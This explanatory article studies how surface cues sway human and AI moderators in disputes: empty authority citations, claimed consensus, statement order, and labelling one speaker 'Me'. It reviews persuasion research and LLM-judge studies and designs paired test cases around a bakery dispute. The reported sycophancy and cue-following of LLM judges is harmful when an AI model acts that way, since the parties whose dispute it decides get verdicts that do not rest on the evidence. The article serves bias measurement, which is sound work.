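# Moderator bias in dispute resolution: how authority citations, claimed consensus and statement order sway judgments, and how to measure it

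## Moderators, disputes and surface cues

Moderator bias in dispute resolution is the tendency of a third party, human or AI, to favor one side for reasons that have little to do with the merits. Psychologists have studied the habits of judgment behind it in readers and listeners since at least the 1950s, and computer scientists have more recently reported similar biases in language models that compare texts. The features that sway a verdict are often small, such as a reference to a rule or which side spoke first.

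Suppose a customer orders a birthday cake from a bakery for ten o'clock. She later complains on a review platform that the cake was not ready until half past eleven, that the name on it was wrong, and that the bakery refused a refund. The owner replies that the cake was ready by a quarter past ten, that the customer wrote the name on the order form herself, and that he offered to redo the icing. He asks the platform to take the review down, and a moderator has to decide whom to support from the two statements alone. The moderator does not have the order form, which would settle the dispute over the name, or a timed message, which might settle the one over the delay.

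The owner's side can be altered slightly in three ways. In one version, he adds "see the platform's rules on unfair reviews", with a link to an empty page. In another, he adds that everyone says the bakery is never late. In a third, he adds nothing, but the platform shows his reply above the complaint instead of below it. None of these edits changes when the cake was ready or who got the name wrong, or gives the reviewer anything more to check. If the reviewer backs the customer in the original and the owner in an edited version, the edit is the likely cause, although people and models also sometimes give a different judgment on a second reading of the same text.

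A moderator is the third party, human or AI, who decides which side of a dispute to support. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on disputes between consumers and merchants on the Chinese platform Dianping, uses "support" to mean that the moderator considers one party's statement more reasonable or credible than the other's. A moderator can therefore support a side without believing everything it says, even when both statements are poor.

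A surface cue is a feature of a statement, or of its presentation, that can move a verdict without adding checkable support for the claim. The owner's empty link is an authority citation, a reference to an outside source, rule or expert offered in support of a claim, whether or not anyone can check it. "Everyone says so" is claimed consensus, an assertion that most people, or some relevant group, agree with one side. A statement's position on the page is also a cue. An order effect is a change in the verdict caused by which side comes first when the content stays the same.

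A sentence can contain both a surface cue and real support. If the link had opened a scan of the order form in the customer's handwriting, the reviewer would have had evidence about the spelling and good reason to change their judgment. Two hundred reviews praising the bakery's punctuality would be weaker evidence about one Saturday, but the reviewer could at least read them. The surface cue is the influence the words still have when nothing checkable supports them. Whether a moderator may sometimes reasonably be swayed by it is a separate question.

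### Who moderates today

Li, Tu and colleagues note that most shopping and review platforms leave disputes between unequal parties, such as a merchant and a single consumer, to volunteers or crowd moderators. They report that China's Consumers Association counted more than 780,000 consumer complaints in the first half of 2024, 27% more than a year earlier. In the disputes they describe, the merchant tends to invoke the platform's rules on malicious reviews and file a detailed explanation, while the consumer, who has less practice with the rules and fewer channels of appeal, struggles to respond in the same way. Because the party that knows the rules better can cite authority more easily, a moderator who gives those citations more weight than they deserve will tend to favour that party.

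Jurors and judges do the same job in court, and arbitrators do it privately for parties who have agreed to accept their award. These moderators usually follow more procedure than a platform reviewer does, including rules of evidence and a fixed order of speaking. A fixed order makes proceedings predictable, but any order effect remains and may favor the same side every time.

An LLM judge is a large language model that a user asks to compare two texts or two sides and give a verdict. Developers mainly use such judges to grade the output of other models. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), calls the two-text version pairwise evaluation. The task is close to moderation, except that a moderator compares statements from two parties rather than, for example, two summaries of a news article. According to the survey, the verdicts can be inconsistent. A model may score one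 text 5 and another 4 when it reads them separately, yet not consistently prefer the first when it sees them together. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. The wording of the instructions can also change the result.

Some AI systems already help decide real disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit provider of arbitration and mediation, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party, documents-only construction cases. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), a legal commentary on AI rules in arbitration, the model was trained on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards. The association has since extended it to commercial cases of the same kind. Both sides must opt in; otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

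The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page sets out the sequence:

1. The parties file position statements, evidence and legal authority.
2. The system summarises this material, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The system analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives feedback.
4. The system drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it.

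The parties see the summaries but never the issue analysis or the draft award.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which a human then reviews. The association maintains that a human always determines the outcome, but this arrangement makes it less clear who decides than its publicity suggests. In the Mondaq commentary, a lawyer argues from practice, without measurements, that a first draft tends to set the tone and substance of the final text and so may limit how far the arbitrator departs from it. A surface cue such as an impressive citation might sway the AI's draft, and the draft might then sway the person who signs the award.

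The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not yet issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association advertises resolution 20–25% faster and savings of 35% or more in construction disputes. Its earlier page, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, attributed the same figures to early testing, so they are best read as the provider's own estimates. When asked at that stage whether the tool suited complex or subjective cases, the association answered "Not yet". It planned to start with cases that had no live witnesses or complicated facts. The bakery dispute is small, but it depends on two people's conflicting memories of a Saturday morning, so it might not have qualified.

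### Two routes to persuasion

The best-known explanation of why people respond to surface cues is the elaboration likelihood model, developed by the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the content of a message. In this model, attitudes change by two routes. On the central route, a person thinks through the arguments and judges whether they hold. On the peripheral route, a person gives the arguments little thought and takes a position because of something attached to the message, such as an expert or attractive source. According to the model, people weigh the arguments when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues.

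Chaiken (1980) similarly distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through the content, from heuristic processing, in which they apply simple decision rules such as "experts are usually right". Her account is now called the heuristic-systematic model. In one of her experiments, participants with little at stake were more persuaded by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one. Participants with more at stake were slightly more persuaded by the unlikable speaker's five arguments.

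Such results are hard to interpret. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) pointed out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* that the number of arguments can itself act as a cue. A listener who is not thinking about the content can still notice that a list is long. Their experiment therefore kept the number of arguments fixed and varied their quality.

They recruited 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, who believed they were rating the broadcast quality of recorded policy statements. Every student heard the same male speaker argue over headphones that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The experimenters varied three things:

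- Personal stake. Half the students read that the university was considering changes for the following year, which would affect them. The other half read that the changes would come in ten years.
- Source. The statement supposedly came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.
- Arguments. The strong version relied on statistics and other data, such as a claim that exams had reversed falling test scores elsewhere. The weak version relied more on opinion and anecdote, including a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions elaborated eight arguments at equal length.

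The students then rated the exam proposal on two measures, which the experimenters converted to a common scale and averaged. Higher numbers mean more agreement. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −.18.

| Personal stake | Supposed source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| High (next year) | Carnegie Commission | .64 | −.38 |
| High (next year) | High-school class | .61 | −.58 |
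| Low (in ten years) | Carnegie Commission | .40 | .25 |
| Low (in ten years) | High-school class | −.12 | −.64 |

Among students who expected to face the exam, replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised agreement by about 1.1 points on average. Attributing the arguments to the Carnegie Commission instead of a high-school class raised it by about 0.1. Among students who would be gone long before the exam began, strong arguments raised agreement by about 0.3 and the Carnegie attribution by about 0.7. Weak arguments attributed to the Commission drew mild agreement from students with no stake and clear disagreement from students with one.

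The statistical evidence is weaker than the result's fame might suggest. Each of the eight conditions had only about 18 students. The interaction between stake and argument quality was reasonably firm (F = 6.05, p < .02), but the interaction between stake and source, which matters more for surface cues, only just reached significance (F = 3.92, p < .05). Argument quality also made some difference among the low-stake students, though it was not statistically significant.

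Students with a low stake recalled as many of the arguments as students with a high stake, and recall bore almost no relation to agreement. A moderator's ability to repeat what each side said is therefore poor evidence that they weighed it. Argument quality also affected students' ratings of the author's qualifications more than the author's label did. They rated the author 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, compared with 6.8 under the Carnegie label and 5.7 under the high-school label.

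Later work gives the pattern qualified support. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement that featured either sports celebrities or average citizens. Argument quality again mattered more when involvement with the product was high, and the endorser mattered more when it was low. Two of the three researchers had also run the 1981 experiment, so the study extends the finding to a new setting but is not an independent check on it. A dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, reports that studies of whether a personal stake produces relatively unbiased thinking had given "somewhat unstable results", and proposes that it does so only among people with little existing knowledge of the topic. On that view, caring about an issue can also mean defending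 what one already believes.

None of these experiments tested moderators. The students heard one side of a policy question and reported an attitude, whereas a moderator hears two sides and picks one. Still, moderators most closely resemble the students with little personal stake in the policy, because a neutral third party by definition has no personal stake in the result. This is worrying because they may lack the motivation to think carefully, although conscience or professional pride may supply it. Petty and colleagues suspected that distraction and the number of people sharing responsibility for evaluating a message would also affect how much thinking people do. A crowd reviewer with a long queue and many fellow voters faces both problems. Attitude change through the peripheral route also tends to fade sooner than change through the central route, but a verdict stays in place after the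 moderator's impression has faded.

### Why language models may follow cues too

The two-route account assumes that thinking is hard work and that people save it for matters that affect them. A language model does not tire over a day of disputes. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and so do more computation on some cases than on others, which is loosely parallel to human ability. But the student's personal stake in next year's exam has no clear counterpart in a model.

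Training data are a more plausible cause. Li, Dong and colleagues observe that language models learn from very large bodies of text and may inherit implicit biases from them, and Li, Tu and colleagues make much the same point about automated moderation. Neither work traces a path from training text to a particular verdict, but one is easy to imagine. In much of what people write, the party that cites a rule is better prepared, and readers tend to accept its claims. A model trained to predict such text could learn to associate citation with acceptance, even when the citation points to nothing. Claimed consensus might work in the same way. The effect of order is harder to explain this way, since moving a statement up the page adds no words that a model could associate with being right, yet LLM judgments are sensitive to order as well.

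The difference in cause affects which remedies might work. If a juror relies on cues because she is tired or indifferent, a shorter day or a duty to give reasons might help, as the two-route account explains. That account gives no reason to expect the equivalent instruction to help a model. A result from one kind of moderator is therefore only a hypothesis about the other, even when both change their verdict on the bakery after reading the same empty link.

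## Deciding when following a cue is an error

A reviewer can be right to change a verdict after a tester edits the case. One who switches to the bakery owner's side because his link opens the order form has judged properly, but one who switches after an empty link seems to have made an error. Many real links are harder to classify, because nobody opens them and the merchant may or may not know the rules. Testers have to decide how to count these cases before running the test, because otherwise they could call any verdict they dislike biased.

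Philosophers have studied the closely related problem of how someone who cannot judge a matter themselves can reasonably choose between two people who both claim to know.

### A novice between two experts

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) calls this the novice/2-experts problem. Two apparent experts give incompatible answers, and the novice either has no opinion on the subject or does not trust it enough to use it. The novice also lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before the decision is due. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two people claim to have seen the same crime. The juror did not see it, but can still ask whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. A platform reviewer judging what happened in the bakery is in much the same position.

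Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people able to assess expertise, including formal credentials;
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

Much of an expert's case consists of statements Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot establish their truth from personal knowledge. The novice can therefore rarely accept the conclusion by seeing that the premises are true and support it, but may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point her opponent makes, while he never answers hers, the novice cannot tell whether her answers are good, but Goldman thinks the pattern is a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign that she knows more. Goldman puts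 much less trust in quick and smooth delivery, which a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can manage without the knowledge.

On interests, he cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may have sponsored the more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

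Goldman suggests that track records may be the best source of evidence about expertise, because a statement that only experts can assess today can become one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. A novice can therefore recognise the expertise of a forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot go out and collect the track records of rival witnesses.

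Two of the surface cues resemble items on this list, so neither is worthless in principle. An authority citation resembles a credential or an expert's appraisal, and claimed consensus resembles agreement from other experts. Statement order doesn't correspond to anything on the list.

The legal scholar Scott Brewer is more doubtful about what a novice can do. In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), he imagines mathematicians who disagree over the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem presenting both sides to a dozen or so non-mathematicians, who then decide. He argues that American courts do something disturbingly close to this when lay judges and jurors choose between scientific witnesses. Because they do not understand the aims and methods of science, they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. Brewer calls the resulting judgments "epistemically arbitrary".

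Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, sets out the four routes that Brewer considers for a lay judge:

- Second-guessing the expert directly, which Brewer quickly dismisses.
- Looking for general failures of reasoning, such as self-contradiction. Few of these are obvious enough for a layperson to notice.
- Judging the expert's demeanour, which has no particular connection to whether the claim is well founded.
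- Comparing credentials. To know which credentials count, the judge must already know whom to trust about credentials, and so on without end. Opposing experts also often have credentials of about the same standing, so the comparison picks no winner.

Dillon considers evenly matched credentials the more serious difficulty, because in practice people stop the regress by relying on familiar markers such as university posts and prestigious journals. Brewer's conclusion that a non-expert will on average do no better than a coin toss applies only when the competing experts are sincere and have roughly equal credentials. In many disputes between merchants and consumers, only one side cites a rule, so the cues are unequal. Whether that difference is evidence of who is right is a separate, empirical question.

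### The case for deference

Someone defending a moderator for following a cue could argue that parties who are right use the cue more often than parties who are wrong, so a moderator who cannot check the claim itself will be right more often by following the cue than by ignoring it.

Parties who are in the right may cite authority more often, because a rule is easier to cite when it supports you and a party who makes one up risks exposure. But the weight a citation deserves also depends on how reliable the authority is. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, points to evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments or chance, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. If he is right, even a genuine expert opinion deserves less weight than people usually give it. His argument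 is weaker where the moderator only has to look up the authority, as with the wording of a platform's rules.

The main objection to following cues is that parties choose them to win. The US Supreme Court remarked in 1858 that litigants could obtain any number of opposing opinions from professed experts. *Trials & tribulations*, an essay on science in the courts, says the most common complaint about scientific witnesses has been that unscrupulous lawyers can find some who will testify to almost anything for money. Goldman, drawing on Brewer, notes that demeanour is an especially untrustworthy guide where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems. A hired expert costs money and has to face cross-examination, whereas the bakery owner can cite an authority by typing "see the platform's rules" in a few seconds, whether or not the cake was late.

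This objection means that a tester cannot assume the cue is connected to the truth just because it would be if nobody were trying to persuade anyone. The cue may still be worth something, since honest parties might find it slightly easier to use than dishonest ones.

Moderators can check the evidence in some disputes but not in others. Hans and Saks suggest that both judges and jurors may have difficulty understanding expert evidence and resolving conflicts between experts. In such cases a moderator may have little besides cues to go on. But a reviewer can open a link. If the page is empty, its value as evidence depends on how often honest and dishonest merchants link to empty pages, and it is hard to see why honest ones would do so more. An LLM judge without web access cannot open the link, so it may be more uncertain than a person would be. Either kind of moderator could still ask for the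 order form, if the platform allowed it.

Even if both premises hold, following the cue raises accuracy only when the moderator gives it the right weight and it adds information the moderator has not already taken into account. Suppose merchants who cite rules also tend to write detailed replies. A moderator who credits both the detail and the citation may be counting one sign of preparation twice.

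Accuracy may not be the only standard either. Brewer's norm of "intellectual due process" requires a decision procedure that is not arbitrary, whatever answer it gives. Dillon describes a court that flips a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red or green. Nobody should accept its verdicts, even though about half would be right. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr, in *Judging Demeanor*, object to juries using a defendant's demeanour as evidence partly because it lets members of dominant groups penalise people from less dominant ones for failing to look innocent. A platform might likewise forbid reliance on a cue that helps slightly on average, if relying on it disadvantages people who have never learned the rules. The tester should then record the ban as a policy, separately from any claim that the cue misleads.

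### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood ratio measures how much a cue should count. It is the frequency of the cue among parties who are right, divided by its frequency among parties who are wrong. The moderator multiplies the odds that a party is right by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers in this and later examples are invented. Suppose that only merchants add links, and that links appear in 40% of merchants' correct statements and 32% of their incorrect ones. The ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.32 = 1.25. If a reviewer first thinks the two sides are equally likely to be right, the odds are 1 to 1. The link changes the odds to 1.25 to 1 in the merchant's favour, a probability of 1.25 ÷ 2.25, or about 56%.

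A missing link must then count as evidence too. Links are missing from 60% of correct statements and 68% of incorrect ones, so a missing link lowers the merchant's chance of being right from 50% to about 47%. If half of all merchants are right, a reviewer with no other evidence who sides with the merchant when there is a link and with the customer when there isn't will be correct in 54% of disputes, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

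That small advantage can also disappear. Merchants who notice that links help win disputes will add more of them, and those who are wrong have at least as much reason to do so. Once links appear in, say, 60% of both correct and incorrect statements, the ratio is 1 and a link is no longer evidence that a statement is correct. Reviewers would have helped cause this by rewarding links. If both parties to a dispute add a link, and the ratio is the same for each, the two links cancel, as in Brewer's problem of evenly matched credentials.

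The ratio also shows when a flip is a mistake even though the cue has some value. Suppose that, without the link, the two statements leave the reviewer 70% sure that the customer is right. A link that favors the other side with a ratio of 1.25 should reduce that to about 65%, so the verdict should stay with the customer. The link justifies changing the verdict only if the reviewer was less than about 56% sure of the customer beforehand. Saks (2023) notes a long-standing fear that lay factfinders give expert testimony too much weight, and a moderator can make the same mistake even with good evidence.

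To estimate a real ratio, the tester needs disputes whose true answer came to light later, for example because the order form turned up. The tester can then count links among the parties who proved right and those who proved wrong, which gives the cue a track record in Goldman's sense. Past verdicts can't stand in for the true answers, because if earlier moderators rewarded links, the winners will have more of them for that reason alone, and links will seem to indicate merit.

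### Five people who agree

Agreement can be much stronger evidence than a link. Suppose five people independently judge whether the cake was late, and each has a 60% chance of being right whether it was late or not. One person's support for the owner has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If all five support the owner, the combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises even odds to a probability of about 88%.

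If four of the five merely copied the first, the odds are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Goldman proves this with two believers, X and Y, and a claim H. In the formula, X stands for "X believes H", Y stands for "Y believes H", and the bar means "given that":

P(X and Y | H) ÷ P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) ÷ P(Y | X, not H)]

The first bracket is the value of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is a blind follower who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

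Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. This can happen because Y saw the event independently or because Y tested X's reasons. If Y agrees with a correct X 80% of the time and with a mistaken X 60% of the time, the second bracket is about 1.33 and their joint support is worth 2 to 1. The number of people on each side can therefore mislead. Three independent witnesses for the customer, at odds of about 3.4 to 1, outweigh five people on the owner's side who all repeat one source.

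Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this, that opinions add nothing when they are not independent, is not true in general. He argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. Copying can carry information, since someone who is good at choosing whom to copy will tend to copy people who are right. But the formula already allows for this, because such a person has a second bracket above 1. The disagreement matters more for a tester who assumes that all copied opinions are worthless without asking how the copiers chose.

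A party can also present opinions that are independent but carefully selected. Suppose the owner knows 20 people who have judged the matter independently, each again right 60% of the time, and he needs five who support him. He will almost certainly find them if he is right, and will still find them about 95% of the time if he is wrong. A reviewer who knows only these five opinions should therefore put the odds that he is right at about 1.05 to 1, or 51%. If the reviewer had chosen the five people at random, the same opinions would have given odds of 7.6 to 1.

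"Everyone says the bakery is never late" provides even less information. It names nobody, so the reviewer cannot learn how many people the owner asked or whether they had ever been to the bakery.

### Order and the chance to reply

Suppose the owner's scanned form has a likelihood ratio of 4 in his favour, and a timed message from the customer has a ratio of 3 in hers, or 1/3 in his. If a reviewer starts from even odds and reads the form first, the odds in the owner's favour go from 1 to 4 and then to 4/3. If the reviewer reads the message first, they go from 1 to 1/3 and then to 4/3. In either order, the reviewer should end up about 57% sure that the owner is right.

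The result holds even if the two documents are related. The first may change what the second means, but the probability of finding both is the same in either reading order. So if a platform sets the display order for reasons unconnected with who is right, position has a likelihood ratio of 1. If reading the same texts in opposite orders produces opposite verdicts, at least one verdict does not follow from the evidence. In a perfectly balanced dispute this may not reduce accuracy, but a coin toss would be fairer than an order that always puts the same party first.

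The exception is when the second speaker can reply to the first. In the bakery dispute, the owner read the complaint before he wrote, so he could answer the point about the misspelled name by saying that the customer filled in the form. If he had written first, he might never have mentioned the form. A reply like this adds content, and a moderator who finds it persuasive may be weighing it correctly.

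Order of presentation and opportunity to reply therefore need separate tests. Swapping two finished statements changes only their presentation, but asking the parties to speak again in the opposite order also changes what they say, which may justify a different verdict. The distinction also limits Goldman's suggestion that unanswered points indicate weaker knowledge. The customer didn't answer the owner's claim about the form because she wrote before he made it. Her silence is evidence about who filled in the form only if the platform gave her a turn to respond.

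### Labelling the cues before testing

Before the first verdict comes in, the tester should write down one of three labels for each cue, together with the reason for it.

| Label | When it applies | How to read a flip towards the party with the cue | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The cue has no bearing on the disputed fact, and no count shows that correct parties use it more | An error, if it exceeds what repeated judging of the same case produces | Owner's reply moved above the complaint |
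| Weak evidence | A count of settled disputes gives a ratio somewhat above 1 | An error only if the other evidence favoured the other side by more than the ratio | Unopened link to the platform's rules, where such a count exists |
| Real evidence | The moderator can check the material, and it bears directly on the disputed fact | Often correct; failing to flip may be the error | Scan of the order form in the customer's handwriting |

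Whether following a cue is an error depends on the claim in dispute and on what the moderator can check. A working link to the platform's rules is evidence of what the rules say, but not of whether the disputed review broke them. If the tester made up the cited rule, a moderator who can look it up has no reason to give the citation any weight, but one who can't might reasonably give it a little if genuine citations tend to come from parties who are right.

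When no count exists and a party can add the cue freely, "empty" is the sensible default, because both sides have an incentive to add it. The tester should state that this is an assumption and change the label for the next test if a count later contradicts it. A test also needs some real evidence, because a moderator that never changed its verdict would make no errors on a set of empty cues, even though it should be persuadable by good reasons.

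## Building the paired cases

A platform can't reliably measure a cue's effect from past verdicts without running an experiment, even if it has years of them on file. Merchants who cite a rule may also have better cases, so they could win more often than merchants who don't, even if the citation had no effect on the moderator.

Suppose a platform has decided 1,000 disputes, and the merchant kept an order form or similar record in half of them. Merchants with records win 70% of the time and merchants without them win 30%, whether or not they cite a rule, but 80% of the merchants with records cite one, compared with 20% of those without. Merchants who cite a rule then win 310 of their 500 disputes (62%), and the others win 190 of 500 (38%). The gap is 24 points, even though citing a rule has no effect on the decision. An analyst could correct for this if the files showed which merchants had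 records, but the files would also have to show everything else that makes one case better than another.

### What past verdicts can establish

*Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms* (Kwan, Yang and Zhang, 2024) studies unusually good records from Taobao, an e-commerce platform owned by Alibaba, where buyers and sellers volunteer as jurors in disputes over transactions. Between June 2016 and February 2018, 155,520 jurors cast about 6.2 million votes on 618,329 disputes. Jurors saw both sides' evidence but not the parties' names, and they voted independently. The majority decided each dispute. About 80% of the jurors were buyers, and sellers complained that these jurors favored other buyers.

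Taobao sends cases to jurors in random batches. Kwan and colleagues also compared buyers and sellers who voted on the same case, so differences between cases cannot explain the result. Seller jurors were about 4 percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to back the seller, a relative increase of about 10% given that sellers received about 40% of votes overall. Jurors could skip cases, but Taobao considers this rare, and Kwan and colleagues found no sign that skipping depended on whether the juror was a buyer or a seller.

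The gap shrank sharply with experience. It was about 23 points among jurors with no experience, but only about 1 point at the experience level of the juror who cast the median vote, who had judged more than 10,000 cases. However, a small group of very active jurors cast most of the votes, and the same formula gives a gap of about 14 points for the median juror. In the researchers' simulation, the bias changed no more than 2% of outcomes when seven votes decided a case.

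Because the records do not include a correct outcome for each dispute, the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from sellers favoring sellers and how much from buyers favoring buyers. Its method also cannot show whether a citation won votes, because it compares jurors within a case, and they all read the same statements with the same citations. Comparing different cases does not isolate the citation's effect either, because the cases differ in other ways. The tester needs the same dispute with and without the citation, and usually has to write one of the two versions.

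### The procedure and how it fails

1. Choose disputes on which careful readers disagree.
2. List the facts and evidence on each side, and keep them the same in every version.
3. Change one cue.
4. Put the cue on each side in turn.
5. Write a control version with a neutral sentence of equal length in the same place.
6. Ask people who do not know the purpose of the test to check that the substance is unchanged.

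In a one-sided dispute, even a biased moderator will usually pick the stronger side, so the test will find little bias. On Taobao, the gap between seller and buyer jurors was about a third larger in ambiguous cases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) tested AI judges and likewise found that most cues mainly flipped verdicts the model was unsure of. A set of only contested disputes will therefore exaggerate how often a cue matters in an ordinary queue. The tester should include some clear disputes and report their results separately.

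Verdicts used to identify a dispute as contested should not also count as results. Kwan and colleagues used the first few votes on each case to classify it and later votes to measure the bias. A tester can do the same with separate groups of readers for the two steps. Using real disputes, such as those Li and colleagues took from Dianping, reduces the risk that the tester unintentionally writes one side better than the other.

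Keeping the facts the same is hard because a cue can introduce new ones. "Rule 12 says customers must report a fault within an hour" cites an authority, but it also adds a claim about what the customer should have done. Generating cues in bulk can introduce other errors. Lukassen and colleagues took their cases from CALM, an earlier benchmark of biases in LLM judges, and found that most of the invented citations in its released file seemed to belong to other items. CALM's data also always put the better answer first, so a judge that simply preferred the first answer would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues generated new citations and shuffled the order of the answers.

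Changing only one cue is especially difficult when the change requires rewriting the text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In one test, the models compared two answers to a maths or science question. Both answers were meant to be correct, but one was clearer and more coherent. A language model rewrote one of them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the content and length. The median model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had the emotional tone, but stayed at about 100% when the worse answer had it.

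The apparent strong bias against emotion may reflect damage the rewrite did to clarity and coherence, which were all that made the better answer better. One angry version opens with a question about whether the answer really has to be spelled out, and its sums are placed between complaints. A model that prefers the other answer may be judging correctly. Some rewrites reversed almost every judge's choice and others almost none, which could mean either that some questions were hard to judge or that some rewrites changed more than the tone. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this but did not have people check the rewrites again. Adding a sentence is safer than rewriting a statement, and if a rewrite is unavoidable, readers should rate its clarity as well.

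The same test shows why testers have to try the cue on each side in turn. Without a citation, the median model chose the better answer 66% of the time. An invented citation on the worse answer raised this to 81%, while one on the better answer lowered it to 41%. The models tended to avoid whichever answer had the citation. A tester who put citations only on the worse answers would have concluded that they did no harm, or even made the models more accurate. In most disputes the tester does not know which side is weaker, which is another reason to try both.

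Adding any sentence can also change a verdict, regardless of its content. Lukassen and colleagues added notes saying that the assistant behind one answer was, for example, female, Muslim or a refugee. These notes changed about 3 more verdicts per 100 than having the model judge the same case again. By the same measure, a control note saying that the assistant was a software engineer changed about 4. Without this control, readers might have mistaken the first result for identity bias.

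The neutral sentence must have no bearing on the dispute. "The bakery was busy that Saturday" would be a poor choice because it suggests a reason for the delay. "I have baked for twenty years" would also be a poor choice because it suggests competence. Swapping the order of two statements adds no words, so the right control for that change is to have the moderator judge the original again.

The final check can fail if readers know what the tester hopes to find, or can guess it from seeing both versions. Each reader should see only one version and list what each party says happened and what evidence that party offers. The tester then compares the lists. Asking readers which party seems more credible would not work, because the cue may sway them too.

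### One speaker as "me"

Some perturbations are specific to disputes. People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot are often part of it, and the transcript they paste in may label them "Me", which doesn't indicate who was right.

In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton tested how sycophancy affects language models' judgments of arguments between Wikipedia editors. They used conversations in which crowdworkers had marked exactly one personal attack, always in the last message. One version of each conversation gave every speaker's username. Each of the other versions replaced one username with "Me" in the speaker labels and answer options but left the messages unchanged. Four models judged whether the conversation ended in an attack, who made it and whose behavior was more problematic, both with the attack visible and with the last message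 removed.

The table gives the share of answers to the question about behavior that named the attacker.

| Speaker labelled "Me" | Attack visible | Attack removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 66.7% | 48.2% |
| The attacker | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Another speaker | 70.5% | 54.8% |

The models recognised a visible attack about equally often in all three conditions (75–76%), so the label mainly affected whom they held responsible. The attacker is not always the person most to blame, but the exchange is identical in each row, so this cannot explain the differences between rows.

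The average combines widely different results. With the attack visible, labelling the attacker "Me" lowered the share from 62% to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 78% to 76% for gpt-4.1-mini. The other two models are about as small as the Llama model, so the average may not apply to stronger models.

Labelling an innocent speaker "Me" seemed to make the models better at identifying the attacker. With the attack visible, accuracy rose by 13.1 points in conversations between two people but fell by 0.7 points in those with six. Farzi and colleagues attribute the gain largely to elimination, since with two speakers, a model that avoids blaming "Me" has only one other person to choose. Most disputes between a customer and a merchant also have two parties, so a tester who gave the label only to the innocent one could mistake a model's bias toward "Me" for accuracy.

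### The bakery dispute in eight versions

The original dispute has two statements of about 40 words each. The customer writes: "I ordered a birthday cake for ten o'clock on Saturday. It was not ready until half past eleven, and the name on it was wrong. I asked for a refund and the bakery refused. I want my review to stay up."

The owner writes: "The cake was ready by a quarter past ten on Saturday. The customer wrote the name on the order form herself, and we iced what she wrote. I offered to redo the icing. I want the review taken down."

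Neither statement refers to the other as "above" or "below", so they can swap places without edits. Each added sentence has ten words and goes at the end of one party's statement.

| Version | Added sentence | Added to | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Neither | Customer |
| Authority citation, customer | "The platform's rules on customer reviews support me on this." | Customer | Customer |
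| Authority citation, owner | "The platform's rules on customer reviews support me on this." | Owner | Customer |
| Claimed consensus, customer | "Everyone who knows about this agrees that I am right." | Customer | Customer |
| Claimed consensus, owner | "Everyone who knows about this agrees that I am right." | Owner | Customer |
| Neutral sentence, customer | "The bakery is on a street near the railway station." | Customer | Customer |
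| Neutral sentence, owner | "The bakery is on a street near the railway station." | Owner | Customer |
| Order swapped | None | Neither | Owner |

Both parties use the same words for each cue, so a difference between the two sides cannot come from a better-written citation. The citation names no particular rule, so it gives the moderator nothing specific to check, and neither does the claimed consensus.

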